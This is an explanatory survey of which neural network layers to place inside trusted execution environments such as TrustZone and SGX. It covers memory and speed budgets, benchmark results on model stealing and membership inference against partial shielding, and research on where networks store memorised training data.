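# Choosing which neural network layers to shield inside a trusted execution environment

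## Why only part of a network goes into secure hardware

A neural network that runs on a phone, a camera or a rented server sits in memory that someone other than its owner controls. The owner can keep it more safely in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the device cannot read. Most TEEs are too small or too slow to run the whole network, so designers put some layers or weights inside (the shielded part) and leave the rest outside (the exposed part). They have to assume that an attacker can copy the exposed part. Researchers have proposed shielding the last layers, the first layers, some of the middle layers, the largest weights, or the parts found to matter most by measurement.

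### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. That result, for a given input, is the layer's activation. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, write the step as

aₗ = f(wₗ aₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

where aₗ₋₁ is the activation of the previous layer, wₗ holds the weights, bₗ holds a second and much smaller set of adjustable numbers (the biases), and f is a simple non-linear function. A common choice of f is ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Running the chain from the input to the last layer is the forward pass, or inference. In an image classifier the last layer gives one score per class.

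Training sets the weights. The training program runs a forward pass on an example with a known answer and computes a loss, a number for how wrong the output was. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight moves a small step against its gradient:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The backward pass needs values computed in the forward pass. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE* that a program that trains inside a TEE has to hold the layers' inputs, outputs and gradients as well as their weights, so training needs more memory than inference.

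Many owners fine-tune a public model, which means they download a pre-trained network that anyone can obtain and continue training it on their own data. This saves a great deal of work compared with training from random weights, but the attacker can download the same pre-trained network.

### TrustZone and SGX

TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm, is one of two TEE technologies that recur in this literature, and it is common in phones and small devices. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) describes a processor that switches between two worlds. The normal world, which papers also call the rich execution environment (REE), runs the main operating system and the applications. The secure world runs a small kernel and a few trusted services. Software in the secure world can address both secure and non-secure memory, but software in the normal world can address only non-secure memory. A memory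 controller can divide the device's main memory into secure and non-secure regions, and only secure software can change the division. To switch worlds, the processor passes through its most privileged mode, where firmware saves the state of one world and restores that of the other. Many of the studies use OP-TEE, an open-source system that runs in the secure world and hosts programs called trusted applications.

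With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an ordinary application can request its own enclave from the processor, which is a protected region inside the application's address space. TrustZone instead gives the whole device one secure side, which its trusted applications share. *YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) states that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines on a server) can read or alter an enclave's contents. Server and desktop studies usually use SGX.

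### Memory, speed and the GPU

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, attributes model splitting to limited TEE memory and the high overhead of accessing accelerators.

Secure memory is small. Mo and colleagues tested their system, which puts the last layers in TrustZone, on a HiKey 960 development board with 4 GB of ordinary memory and 16 MiB of secure memory. The trusted application got 14 MiB of the secure memory, and the TEE's own run-time software got 2 MiB. In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) put the limit for trusted applications under the OP-TEE of that time at roughly 7 MB, and the memory needed to run MobileNet-v2, a network meant for phones, at 630 MB. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports that microcontrollers have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, which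 must also hold the software that executes the shielded layers.

The size of secure memory is partly a matter of configuration. In the HiKey 960 firmware, Arm (2017) reserved 32 MB for OP-TEE and made the top 16 MB secure by default. OP-TEE's documentation describes another setup that leaves 30 MB for trusted applications, and says developers can change the sizes. But the rest of the device can't use memory that is reserved as secure. *FlexServe* (2026), which describes a system for running language models on phones, reports that when 8 GB of secure memory was permanently reserved, the throughput of a database in the normal world fell from 1,545.51 to 882.81 transactions per second, a loss of 43%.

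The memory limit has largely disappeared on servers. Gu and colleagues had 128 MB of protected memory on Intel's Skylake processors. Intel now lists a maximum of 256 MB for processors before its third-generation Xeon Scalable line and up to 512 GB per socket since then, although some models offer less. The limit remains on phones and laptops. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Amulet* that TEEs with larger secure memory are mostly found on cloud processors.

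A model too large for secure memory can be kept encrypted outside it and loaded one layer at a time, but this slows inference. VanNostrand and colleagues estimated the delay for LeNet, a tiny 11-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, on a Raspberry Pi 3. An unprotected forward pass took 8.23 milliseconds, and loading layer by layer would add about 33 milliseconds. Switching between the normal and secure worlds, at 75.1 microseconds per switch, accounts for under 2 milliseconds of the added time, and decryption for nearly all the rest. The estimate may be too high because it applies the measured time for decrypting one block to every byte of the model. However, Liu and colleagues built and ran such a scheme, and they also found a significant slowdown, with only marginal savings in typical memory use.

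The second constraint is speed, mainly because of the GPU. A GPU sends its own requests to memory, and according to Arm's guide, not every such device can mark its requests as secure or non-secure. In most of the designs discussed here, the GPU belongs to the normal world. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), for example, treats the GPU and its memory as visible to the device's owner. Anything that runs there in plain form is exposed, and anything kept inside the TEE has to run on the processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier measurements in which computation inside a TEE was about 30 times slower than on a GPU, and shielding a whole model raised latency by up to 50 times. More recently, *FlexServe* reported that a language model took 30.06 seconds in TrustZone on the processor, against 1.94 seconds in the normal world on the phone's neural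 processing unit (NPU), which is built for this kind of arithmetic. *TZ-LLM* (2025) lets the secure world take turns on the NPU, and where hardware allows that, there is less reason to split the model.

### A worked count on ResNet18

Saving memory and saving time require shielding different layers. ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 weighted layers, is an example. Most of those layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a set of small filters across the image, or across the previous layer's activation, and computes one number per filter at each position. Each filter's numbers form a grid called an output channel. The layer reuses the same filter weights at every position, so it can do a lot of arithmetic with few weights.

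Zhang and colleagues count the multiplications and additions in a convolution as

operations = 2 × input channels × kernel area × output height × output width × output channels

where the kernel area is the height times the width of a filter. For a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, the count is 2 × inputs × outputs.

The layer sizes come from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), for images of 224×224 pixels. He and colleagues count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, but we count them as two. The first convolution has three input channels (red, green and blue), 64 filters of 7×7 and an output of 112×112, so it has 3 × 49 × 64 = 9,408 weights and needs 2 × 9,408 × 112 × 112 ≈ 236 million operations. A late convolution has 512 input channels, 512 filters of 3×3 and an output of 7×7, so it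 has 512 × 9 × 512 = 2,359,296 weights and needs 2 × 2,359,296 × 7 × 7 ≈ 231 million operations. The table also includes the final fully connected layer, which turns 512 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes. It uses four bytes per weight and a total of 3.6 billion operations, twice the 1.8 billion reported in the paper.

| Layer | Weights | Memory for weights | Operations | Share of all operations |
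|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 9,408 | 37 KiB | 236 million | 6.6% |
| Late 3×3 convolution | 2,359,296 | 9 MiB | 231 million | 6.4% |
| Final fully connected layer | 512,000 | 2 MiB | 1 million | 0.03% |

The two convolutions take almost the same amount of computation, but one has 251 times as many weights as the other. The amount of computation is similar across convolutions mostly by design. Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the number of filters wherever the height and width of the activation halved, to keep the time per layer constant.

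A designer who is short of memory will therefore favor the early layers. The 14 MiB on the HiKey board can hold one late convolution but not two. It can also hold the weights of the first 13 weighted layers, about 10.4 MiB, though these layers do roughly three quarters of the arithmetic. A designer who is short of time will prefer the final layer, which needs 54 times the memory of the first convolution but less than a two-hundredth of its operations. If the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, moving the first convolution or a late one inside would nearly triple the running time of the whole network (0.93 + 0.07 × 30 ≈ 3), while moving the final layer would add under 1%. This rough estimate leaves out the time spent switching between the normal and secure worlds.

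A layer's inputs and outputs also take up memory. The first convolution produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 numbers, or 3.1 MiB, about 85 times the size of its weights. The late convolution produces 98 KiB. With weights, inputs and outputs included, the first convolution needs about 3.7 MiB and the late one about 9.2 MiB. The late layer therefore needs about 2.5 times as much memory as the first, compared with 251 times as much for weights alone. If the next layer runs outside the TEE, the first layer's 3.1 MiB output also has to leave the TEE for every image.

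### Three assets and their attackers

Budgets settle what fits. What ought to go inside depends on what the owner, or someone else, stands to lose.

One asset to protect is the model's weights. VanNostrand and colleagues treat a model as proprietary when its architecture is custom or its training data were private. The attacker in this case is the person who holds the device, who controls the operating system, can read all memory and storage outside the TEE, and can query the model as often as they like. The attacker's aim is model stealing, which means building a copy that performs the same task.

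The privacy of the training data is a separate concern because it affects the people whose records were used in training, who may have no connection with the device. Mo and colleagues defend against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. They assume the attacker has full access to the normal world and may be the device's user, malicious software the user has installed, or a compromised operating system.

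The third asset is the user's input, such as a photograph sent to a classifier in the cloud. In this case, the cloud operator owns the device and the user needs protection. Gu and colleagues assume the attacker can copy files and take snapshots of memory, either after breaking into the server's system software or as an insider such as a cloud administrator. Protecting the input is mostly unnecessary on a phone. Mao and colleagues exclude it because the input already belongs to the person holding the device.

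Zhang and colleagues reviewed fifteen systems that divide networks between TEEs and GPUs, and sorted ten of them into five groups by what they shield. Four groups each shield a different part of the network: the last layers, the first layers, randomly chosen intermediate layers (as in SOTER), or the largest weights (as in a system they call Magnitude). The fifth shields the non-linear steps, which take little compute, and sends disguised weights to the GPU, so its security depends more on the disguise than on the choice of layers. TensorShield, a later system that ranks parts by measured importance, is closer to the first four groups.

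| Shielded part | Example | Asset the designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | DarkneTZ, by Mo and colleagues | Privacy of the training data |
| First layers | YerbaBuena, by Gu and colleagues | The user's input |
| Intermediate layers | SOTER | The owner's weights |
| Largest weights | Magnitude | The owner's weights |
| Parts ranked by measured importance | TensorShield | The owner's weights |

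AegisDNN does not fit the scheme. Zhang and colleagues place it among the intermediate-layer designs, but its paper's title refers to dependable and timely execution, which means getting correct results on schedule, not secrecy.

The third column also affects how to interpret the test results. Gu and colleagues leave the later layers as plain text in the cloud server's ordinary memory because their scheme was never meant to hide those weights. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless tested a first-layers scheme, along with the others, against model stealing and membership inference. A bad result in those tests is a good reason not to rely on shielding the first layers to protect weights, but it is little evidence of how well that shielding hides a photograph.

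Nearly all of this work assumes that the TEE itself is secure. Zhang and colleagues exclude side channels, which are attacks that infer secrets from traces such as running time or patterns of memory access. VanNostrand and colleagues also exclude attacks on the hardware and tampering before the device starts up. Gu and colleagues assume the processor's firmware is patched against Foreshadow, a known attack on SGX. Assuming a secure TEE is fairly generous for TrustZone boards. The secure region on the HiKey 960 is part of the board's main memory, and according to Arm's guide, an attacker can read or modify off-chip memory more easily than memory on the chip. Measurements of what an attacker gains from the exposed part of the network therefore leave out anything that leaks from the TEE.

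## What an attacker does with the exposed layers

An attacker who copies the exposed part of a network has most of a working model but must replace the shielded layers. Zhang and colleagues used a public model to do this in a benchmark published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They ran the same three-step attack against one system from each of their five groups, so the strategies can be compared.

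### Building the surrogate

The attacker first works out the victim's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) from the exposed part and the model's outputs. The attacker then downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture and replaces its weights with the victim's wherever the victim's are exposed. If the owner shields the first four layers, the resulting surrogate has the public model's first four layers and the victim's remaining layers. If the owner shields the largest weights instead, the attacker replaces individual weights rather than whole layers. The attacker may have to train a new final layer, because a public model that sorts images into 1,000 classes, for example, has no final layer that fits a victim with 100.

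The next step is model stealing, in which the attacker feeds images to the victim, records the predicted labels, and trains the surrogate on these pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the published code of Knockoff Nets, an established method for copying a model from its outputs, and allowed queries amounting to less than 1% of the training data. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, that means fewer than 500 queries, or under five per class on average. In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) simulate the same attack with unlabelled images from the victim's validation set, and typically train the surrogate for 100 passes through them.

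The last step is membership inference, in which the attacker guesses whether a record was in the victim's training set. A network is usually more confident about records it was trained on, but the victim returns only a label, so the attacker uses the surrogate's confidence scores (its estimated probabilities for each class) instead. To interpret these scores, the attacker trains a stand-in network on other data, where they know which records were used in training, and then trains a small classifier to distinguish those records from others by the stand-in's scores. The attacker then applies this classifier to the surrogate's scores for the record in question. The guess can be accurate only if the copied weights reproduce the victim's higher confidence on its training records.

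### Twelve victims

The main results cover three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) on four datasets, which makes twelve cases. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32×32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. STL-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles. UTKFace contains photographs of faces to be sorted into four racial categories. Zhang and colleagues made every victim model by fine-tuning a public one. They also tested ResNet34 and VGG19. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, combines the results for all five networks into twenty cases.

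The team set up each defence as its designers recommend. DarkneTZ shielded only the final layer, Serdab the first four layers, SOTER a random 20% of the layers, and Magnitude the largest 1% of the weights.

The main measure of model stealing is the surrogate's accuracy on test images. A second measure, fidelity, is the share of test images on which the surrogate and the victim give the same answer, right or wrong. A third, the attack success rate, is how often images altered to fool the surrogate also fool the victim. For membership inference, the main measure is the accuracy of the attack just described. A variant of that attack uses the surrogate's gradients and loss instead of its confidence scores.

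The membership tests use separate victim models, because the owner trains on only one of four parts of each dataset. These victims fit their training data almost perfectly. ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 classified 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 61.69% of its test images. Li and colleagues note that such overfitting is a primary cause of membership leakage. These victims are therefore fairly easy targets, and one with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy would probably leak less under any of the shields.

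### The two baselines

Zhang and colleagues compare every result with a no-shield baseline, where the whole victim model is exposed, and a black-box baseline, where the whole model is inside the TEE and the attacker has only its predicted labels and the matching public model. Relative attack accuracy is the attack's accuracy divided by its accuracy in the black-box baseline, so 1.00× means the exposed part gives the attacker no advantage.

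For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the baselines are as follows.

| Measure | No shield | Fully shielded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's test accuracy | 81.63% | 15.41% | 5.30× |
| Fidelity | 95.40% | 15.49% | 6.16× |
| Attack success rate | 100.00% | 25.98% | 3.85× |
| Membership inference, confidence scores | 82.75% | 50.00% | 1.66× |
| Membership inference, gradients | 89.07% | 50.0% | 1.78× |

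The figures in the no-shield column don't quite match Zhang and colleagues' description of this attacker as using the victim directly. An exact copy would have a fidelity of 100% and the victim's own accuracy of 79.94%. The program may have trained the copy a little further on the queried labels. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the baselines.

Across the twelve cases, the average no-shield ratio in the results table is 4.28× for stealing and 1.39× for membership inference. The averages are 4.26× and 1.39× in the paper's discussion of results, and 4.24× and 1.36× in its introduction. Averaging the ratios from the individual rows gives 4.29× for stealing. With twenty cases, Li and colleagues report 4.57× and 1.37×.

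These ratios depend on how well an attacker can do with almost no information. On UTKFace, which has four classes, the surrogate of a fully shielded ResNet18 scores 45.41%. The no-shield surrogate scores 90.78%, a ratio of only 2.00×, though the theft is as complete as on CIFAR-100. Membership inference has a baseline of 50%, so its ratio cannot exceed 2.00×. An average of 1.39× means the attacker is right about 70% of the time.

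### What the public model adds

Earlier papers reported much better protection, partly because they tested weaker or different attackers. According to Li and colleagues' survey, DarkneTZ tested membership inference, while SOTER and Magnitude tested model stealing. The survey lists no attack for Serdab. Zhang and colleagues say that the attackers in the DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers did not start from a public model.

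Without a public model, the attacker has to start with random weights in place of the shielded layers. The exposed layers that follow were trained on particular activations, which random layers don't produce. The attacker then has to learn all the missing weights from a few hundred labelled images, and a single late convolution in ResNet18 has 2.4 million weights. A public model supplies layers that share an origin with the exposed ones. Fine-tuning has changed the victim's layers, but the public layers still compute something similar, so the attacker only needs the queries to correct the mismatch.

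The attack on ShadowNet shows how close fine-tuned weights can stay to the public ones. ShadowNet disguises the weights it sends to the GPU by adding random masks to a layer's filters and shuffling their order. Some filters share a mask and others are just the mask itself, so Zhang and colleagues could remove the masks by subtracting filters from one another. They then matched each recovered filter to the nearest filter in the same layer of the public model and gave it that filter's position. This put more than 95% of the filters back in the right place, which would hardly have been possible if fine-tuning had changed them much.

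However, the public model is not enough by itself. The attacker in the black-box baseline also has it, and reaches only 15.41% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18. Any higher result against a partial shield comes from the exposed weights. The benchmark does not measure how much the public model contributes, because it has no test in which the attacker has the exposed weights but fills in the shielded layers with random numbers.

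### The query budget and confidence scores

The black-box baseline also depends on how many queries the attacker can send to the victim. More labelled examples usually improve a surrogate even when the TEE hides every weight, but they add little for an attacker who already has the whole model. If more queries raised the fully shielded score for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 to 50%, the no-shield ratio would fall from 5.30× to 1.63×, even though the exposed model would be just as easy to steal.

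Zhang and colleagues varied the query budget on CIFAR-100 from 50 to 30,000, which is 60% of the training set's size and 60 times the limit in the main tests. They compared a fully shielded model with TEESlice, their own design, and found no significant difference in the surrogate's accuracy (p = 0.81). They did not repeat the sweep for the five older systems. The relative accuracies of those systems apply to an attacker with few queries. A larger budget would probably bring them closer to 1.00×, mainly by raising the surrogate's accuracy against a fully shielded model.

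The small query budget conflicts with the unlimited queries that VanNostrand and colleagues allow their attacker. Unless software inside the TEE counts queries, probably nothing would stop someone who holds the device from making more. They may run short of suitable images, however, and Zhang and colleagues describe their attacker as having a small amount of data.

The other assumption behind the baseline is that the victim returns only a label. To support it, Zhang and colleagues examined popular Android apps for eight tasks, three apps per task, and found that all of them returned only labels. (Their list has 24 entries but 20 different names, because three face-recognition apps appear more than once.)

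Full shielding would protect less if an app returned confidence scores. The no-shield membership attack uses only the victim's confidence scores, so it would also work on a fully shielded model that returned them. The baseline for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 would then rise from 50% to 82.75%. Stealing the model should also become easier, since 100 probabilities carry more information than one label, but the benchmark does not measure how much easier.

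### When the architecture or the public model does not match

The attack needs a public model whose layers have the same shapes as the victim's. Attackers can often find one because people commonly fine-tune standard networks, and the exposed layers reveal a lot about the shielded ones. If only the final layer of a ResNet18 is shielded, the attacker knows that it takes in 512 numbers and produces one score per class, which leaves little to guess. A gap in the middle is harder to fill because any number of layers could lie between the exposed parts, even though the activations on either side have known sizes.

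Zhang and colleagues varied what the attacker knows about the architecture, but only in attacks on TEESlice, which exposes no privately trained weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the surrogate scored 10.90% when the attacker knew the full structure of the protected model, 18.33% when they knew only which public model it was built on, and 7.78% when they used the architecture of the original victim. Knowing less did not hurt the attacker here, but a wrong guess could hurt much more under a partial shield, where the attacker copies private weights that only fit into layers of the right shape. TEESlice is meant to be equivalent to full shielding, so the 2.4-fold difference between the highest and lowest scores suggests that the black-box baseline, and every ratio that uses it, could shift noticeably with the choice of surrogate.

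When a company designs its own architecture and trains it from scratch, no public model shares an origin with its layers, unlike those of the twelve victims. In *TBNet*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat the architecture as valuable property that the TEE should hide. An attacker on a model trained from scratch would have to fill in the missing weights with random numbers, much like the attackers in the earlier papers, so a partial shield should protect the model better than the benchmark suggests. How much better would depend on how many weights are missing and how many queries the attacker can make.

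A victim fine-tuned for an unusual task, such as reading medical scans, falls in between. Its architecture may match a public model exactly, but fine-tuning may have changed its weights more than it would for a network that sorts everyday photographs. The public layers would then be a poorer substitute for the shielded ones, but the exposed layers would contain more of what the victim had learned. It is therefore unclear whether the attacker or the defender would benefit.

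Some later work keeps these assumptions. Sun and colleagues give their attacker a public model with the victim's architecture, label-only answers and queries of at most 1% of the training data. They also simulate this attack to decide what to shield, so their design is tuned to the same conditions. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review of attacks and defences, still cites the benchmark on the limitations of partial shielding.

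### Activations that cross the boundary

An attacker without a good public model may still be able to replace the shielded layers, because in many designs activations pass between the normal world and the TEE. Liu, Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker who records the inputs and outputs of the shielded layers can train substitutes for them. Each recorded pair is a training example for the missing part alone, and it contains far more information than a label. Li and colleagues point out that for a single convolution, the attacker can skip training and solve linear equations for the weights. In the late ResNet18 convolution with 512 input channels and 3×3 filters, each filter has 4,608 unknown weights. Every image gives 49 equations per filter, one for each position in the 7×7 output, so about 95 images could be enough in principle. The danger is greatest when the attacker can see both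 the input and output of the shielded part, as with intermediate layers, or with first layers when the attacker supplies the image. If the TEE holds the last layers and returns only a label, the attacker sees the input but not the detailed output. The benchmark's attack uses copied weights and labels, not recorded activations, so it may understate the risk for designs that leave this traffic unprotected. Some designs mask the activations with random numbers before they leave the TEE. TBNet instead sends activations only into the TEE, which returns only the final result.

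## Which layers hold what a model learned from its own data

The attack on a partly shielded network succeeds when public layers can replace the shielded ones. Designers therefore want to know which layers hold what the model learned from the owner's data, and which hold skills that any similar network has. Most of the experiments on this question do not involve TEEs, and they measure several different things.

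### Copying layers from one task to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, 2014) tested how well layers trained for one task work for another. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them so that training could not change them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general; if it performed worse, they might be specific to A.

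A worse result could also mean that new upper layers have trouble fitting any frozen lower layers, even suitable ones. As a control, the team copied layers from network B itself, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. Freezing the first one or two layers did not lower accuracy. Freezing the first three to six did, with the largest losses at four and five, and accuracy was nearly back to normal by six or seven. The middle layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and retraining only the upper layers did not produce an equally good fit.

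With this control, Yosinski and colleagues separated the two effects. The first two layers transferred from task A to task B almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Most of the drop came from splitting co-adapted layers at layers 3 to 5, and from features specific to task A at layers 6 and 7.

Task similarity mattered a great deal in the later layers. When the team repeated the experiment with man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, accuracy dropped by 25% with seven layers copied, compared with 8% for the random halves. Random weights did worse than layers copied from even a distant task. With three or more random layers at the bottom, accuracy was close to chance, although training failed to converge in at least one of these cases and other settings might have worked better.

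These results suggest that hiding the first layers does little to stop someone from stealing a model, because public layers can replace them. Later layers are harder to replace, especially if the owner's task is unlike the public model's. The attacker has far less data than Yosinski's team did, with a few hundred labels instead of about 645,000 images to train the new layers. On the other hand, a fine-tuned victim shares its origin with the public model, while networks A and B started separately. The attacker can also train the copied layers instead of freezing them. When the team did this, the drop in accuracy in the control disappeared, and networks that began with layers from A were on average 1.6% more accurate than those trained only on B.

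### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested how much a trained network depends on each layer by replacing that layer's weights with either the random weights it had before training or newly drawn random ones. They left every other layer as trained and measured the test error without retraining. They called a layer critical if the error rose sharply and ambient ("robust" in the 2022 journal version) if it barely changed.

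The simplest case was a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Putting new random weights in any layer reduced the network to guessing. But when the team reset each layer to its own starting weights, only the first layer was critical. Training had apparently not needed to change the later layers' starting weights much. VGG networks, which are plain chains of convolutions followed by fully connected layers, showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with the critical layers near the input.

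ResNets behaved differently. They consist of blocks, each with a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output, so most of the signal can get past a damaged block. The critical blocks were spread through the network, often at the start of a stage, where the activation changes size and the skip connection can't simply copy it. The remaining blocks often survived both kinds of reset. Zhang, Bengio and Singer averaged the error over single resets of these remaining blocks:

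| Network | Dataset | Error as trained | Mean error after one reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

There were more dispensable blocks in the deeper network and fewer on the harder dataset. In smaller ResNets such as ResNet18, many blocks that were dispensable on CIFAR-10 became sensitive on ImageNet.

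A designer can't predict the effect of resetting several layers by adding up the effects of resetting each one. Resetting all the individually robust layers at once generally ruined the deeper networks, even though resetting any one of them did little harm. Resetting every other layer or block worked much better, and with a suitable choice about half the layers could be reset at once. Shielding a set of layers together may therefore hinder an attacker considerably, even if each layer looks unimportant on its own.

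Which layers matter most also depends on how the owner trains the network. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) took fifty ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet by different methods and randomised one layer at a time. They measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, on a scale from 0% to 100%. One convolution in the third stage averaged 36% across the models, but scored 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns. No layer was dispensable in every model. Modern training recipes and several self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, made early layers more important and left many deeper ones with little effect.

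The first convolution and the final classification layer were critical in all fifty models. Yet Yosinski's team could swap the first layer between tasks with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that shielding it would do little to prevent theft. The two results are compatible because a reset replaces a layer with random numbers, whereas an attacker replaces it with a public layer. A ranking based on random resets would lead the owner to hide weights that the model needs but that contain almost nothing private.

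### Where memorised records sit

Protecting training records is a different problem, because a network can classify new images well without remembering any particular image it was trained on. A year before DarkneTZ, *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure how much each layer exposes about the training records.

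They divided a training set into a private half and a non-private half, and trained VGG-7, a small convolutional network, on the private half. Then they took one layer at a time, froze the others and made two versions. In one they fine-tuned the chosen layer on the private half again, which encouraged it to overfit. In the other they fine-tuned it on both halves. For each version they calculated the average loss on the non-private half minus the average loss on the private half. Calling these gaps ε_s for the overfitted version and ε_b for the other, the layer's exposure is

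R = (ε_s − ε_b) / ε_s

For example, if the gap is 0.8 in the overfitted version and 0.4 in the other, R is 0.5. The first layer had the lowest exposure on all three datasets. The last convolutional layer had the highest, at 0.63 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

This supports putting late layers in the TEE, but not necessarily the last one. Memorisation peaked in the last convolutional layer, which would be left unprotected if the TEE held only the final fully connected layer. The method measures how much a layer can memorise when only that layer can change. In ordinary training all the layers change together, so memorisation may end up elsewhere.

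Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked at networks after ordinary training and found no such concentration. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels chosen at random. A network can reproduce a random wrong label only by memorising it, so these images served as markers. The team trained two ResNets and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and ran several tests:

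- They compared the gradients from correctly and wrongly labelled images. The wrongly labelled tenth contributed about as much to the size of the gradients as all the other images together, but it did so throughout the network, with no layer standing out.
- They put single layers back to earlier points in training. Doing this to the final layers had little effect on the memorised labels. The layers that did matter differed between architectures, and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.
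- They reset one layer completely, froze the others and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the wrong labels with nearly 100% accuracy, although the retrained layer had never seen those images.

The retraining test is the most relevant to a shield. When a retrained layer restores the memorised labels, the other layers already held what the network needed to reproduce them, so hiding that one layer need not hide the records. As Maini and colleagues point out, a failure to restore the labels doesn't prove the opposite, because the retrained layer may just have settled on a different solution. They also retrained on the correctly labelled 90% of the data, far more than an attacker would get from a few hundred queries.

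Memorisation was concentrated in individual neurons. The team switched off the most influential neurons or channels one by one until the network's prediction for an image changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons or channels for a wrongly labelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and they were scattered over many layers. Shielding only some layers would therefore miss some of them, whichever layers were chosen. Memorising random wrong labels is an extreme case, but the team found a similar spread for unusual images with correct labels.

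#### Why later activations reveal more

Several newer studies seem to point to the last layers again. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, trained a separate membership classifier on the activations of each layer. The classifiers for deeper layers were consistently more accurate. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related test that adds a small classifier after each block of a vision transformer to predict random labels assigned to the training images. Accuracy was near zero after the first block but high after later ones.

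However, these studies examine activations, whereas a shield hides weights. An activation depends on every layer before it, so if each layer adds a little memorisation, the activations will reveal more with depth even if no single late layer contributes much.

In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) measured memorisation at different layers of encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The encoders were trained without labels. They compared encoders trained with and without a given image. If training on the image made the encoder's outputs for two altered copies of it more alike, they counted that as memorisation, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a ResNet9 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.091 after the first convolution to 0.308 after the eighth, with each convolution after the first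 adding between 0.027 and 0.034. Because these increases are nearly equal, they give a designer little reason to prefer shielding the last layers, even though the total score is highest there.

#### Results for stages and single weights

Fang and Kim published two papers in 2026 that appear to disagree about whether memorisation can be separated from useful learning. Their *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks* compares a network trained on a whole dataset with one trained on half of it. If a layer treats all images alike, its activations should differ between the two networks by about the same amount for images that both had seen and images that only one had seen. In ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, trained on TinyImageNet, no disparity between these two groups of images appeared before the fourth and last stage. In VGG19 it appeared earlier than in the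 shallower VGG11, and in a transformer-like network it began in the third of four stages. The disparity tended to begin where further layers stopped adding much to accuracy on new images, and Fang and Kim concluded that privacy risk and general learning are in different regions of a network.

The other paper, *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights* (Fang and Kim, 2026), scores individual weights. Fang and Kim trained a model further so that it still fit its training records but lost accuracy on others, and recorded which weights influenced this most. A very small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the privacy risk, and most of these also mattered for accuracy. In a ResNet18, the correlation between the weights' scores for privacy risk and for importance to accuracy was 0.83 overall and 0.94 in the convolutional layers. Most weights in the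 last fully connected layers posed little privacy risk.

The two papers probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Differences between training records and other images can become visible in the last stage of a ResNet, while the weights that produce those differences also help the model do its task. The weight scores are more relevant to a TEE designer, since the shield hides weights. But neither experiment hides a layer from an attacker and measures how much less accurate the membership guesses become.

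The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also describes the evidence on where memorisation occurs as inconclusive, and the location as dependent on the task and architecture. For language models, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorisation is spread through the model, with peaks in the lower layers. There is decent evidence that late activations reveal more about training records, but much weaker evidence that the late weights alone are responsible.

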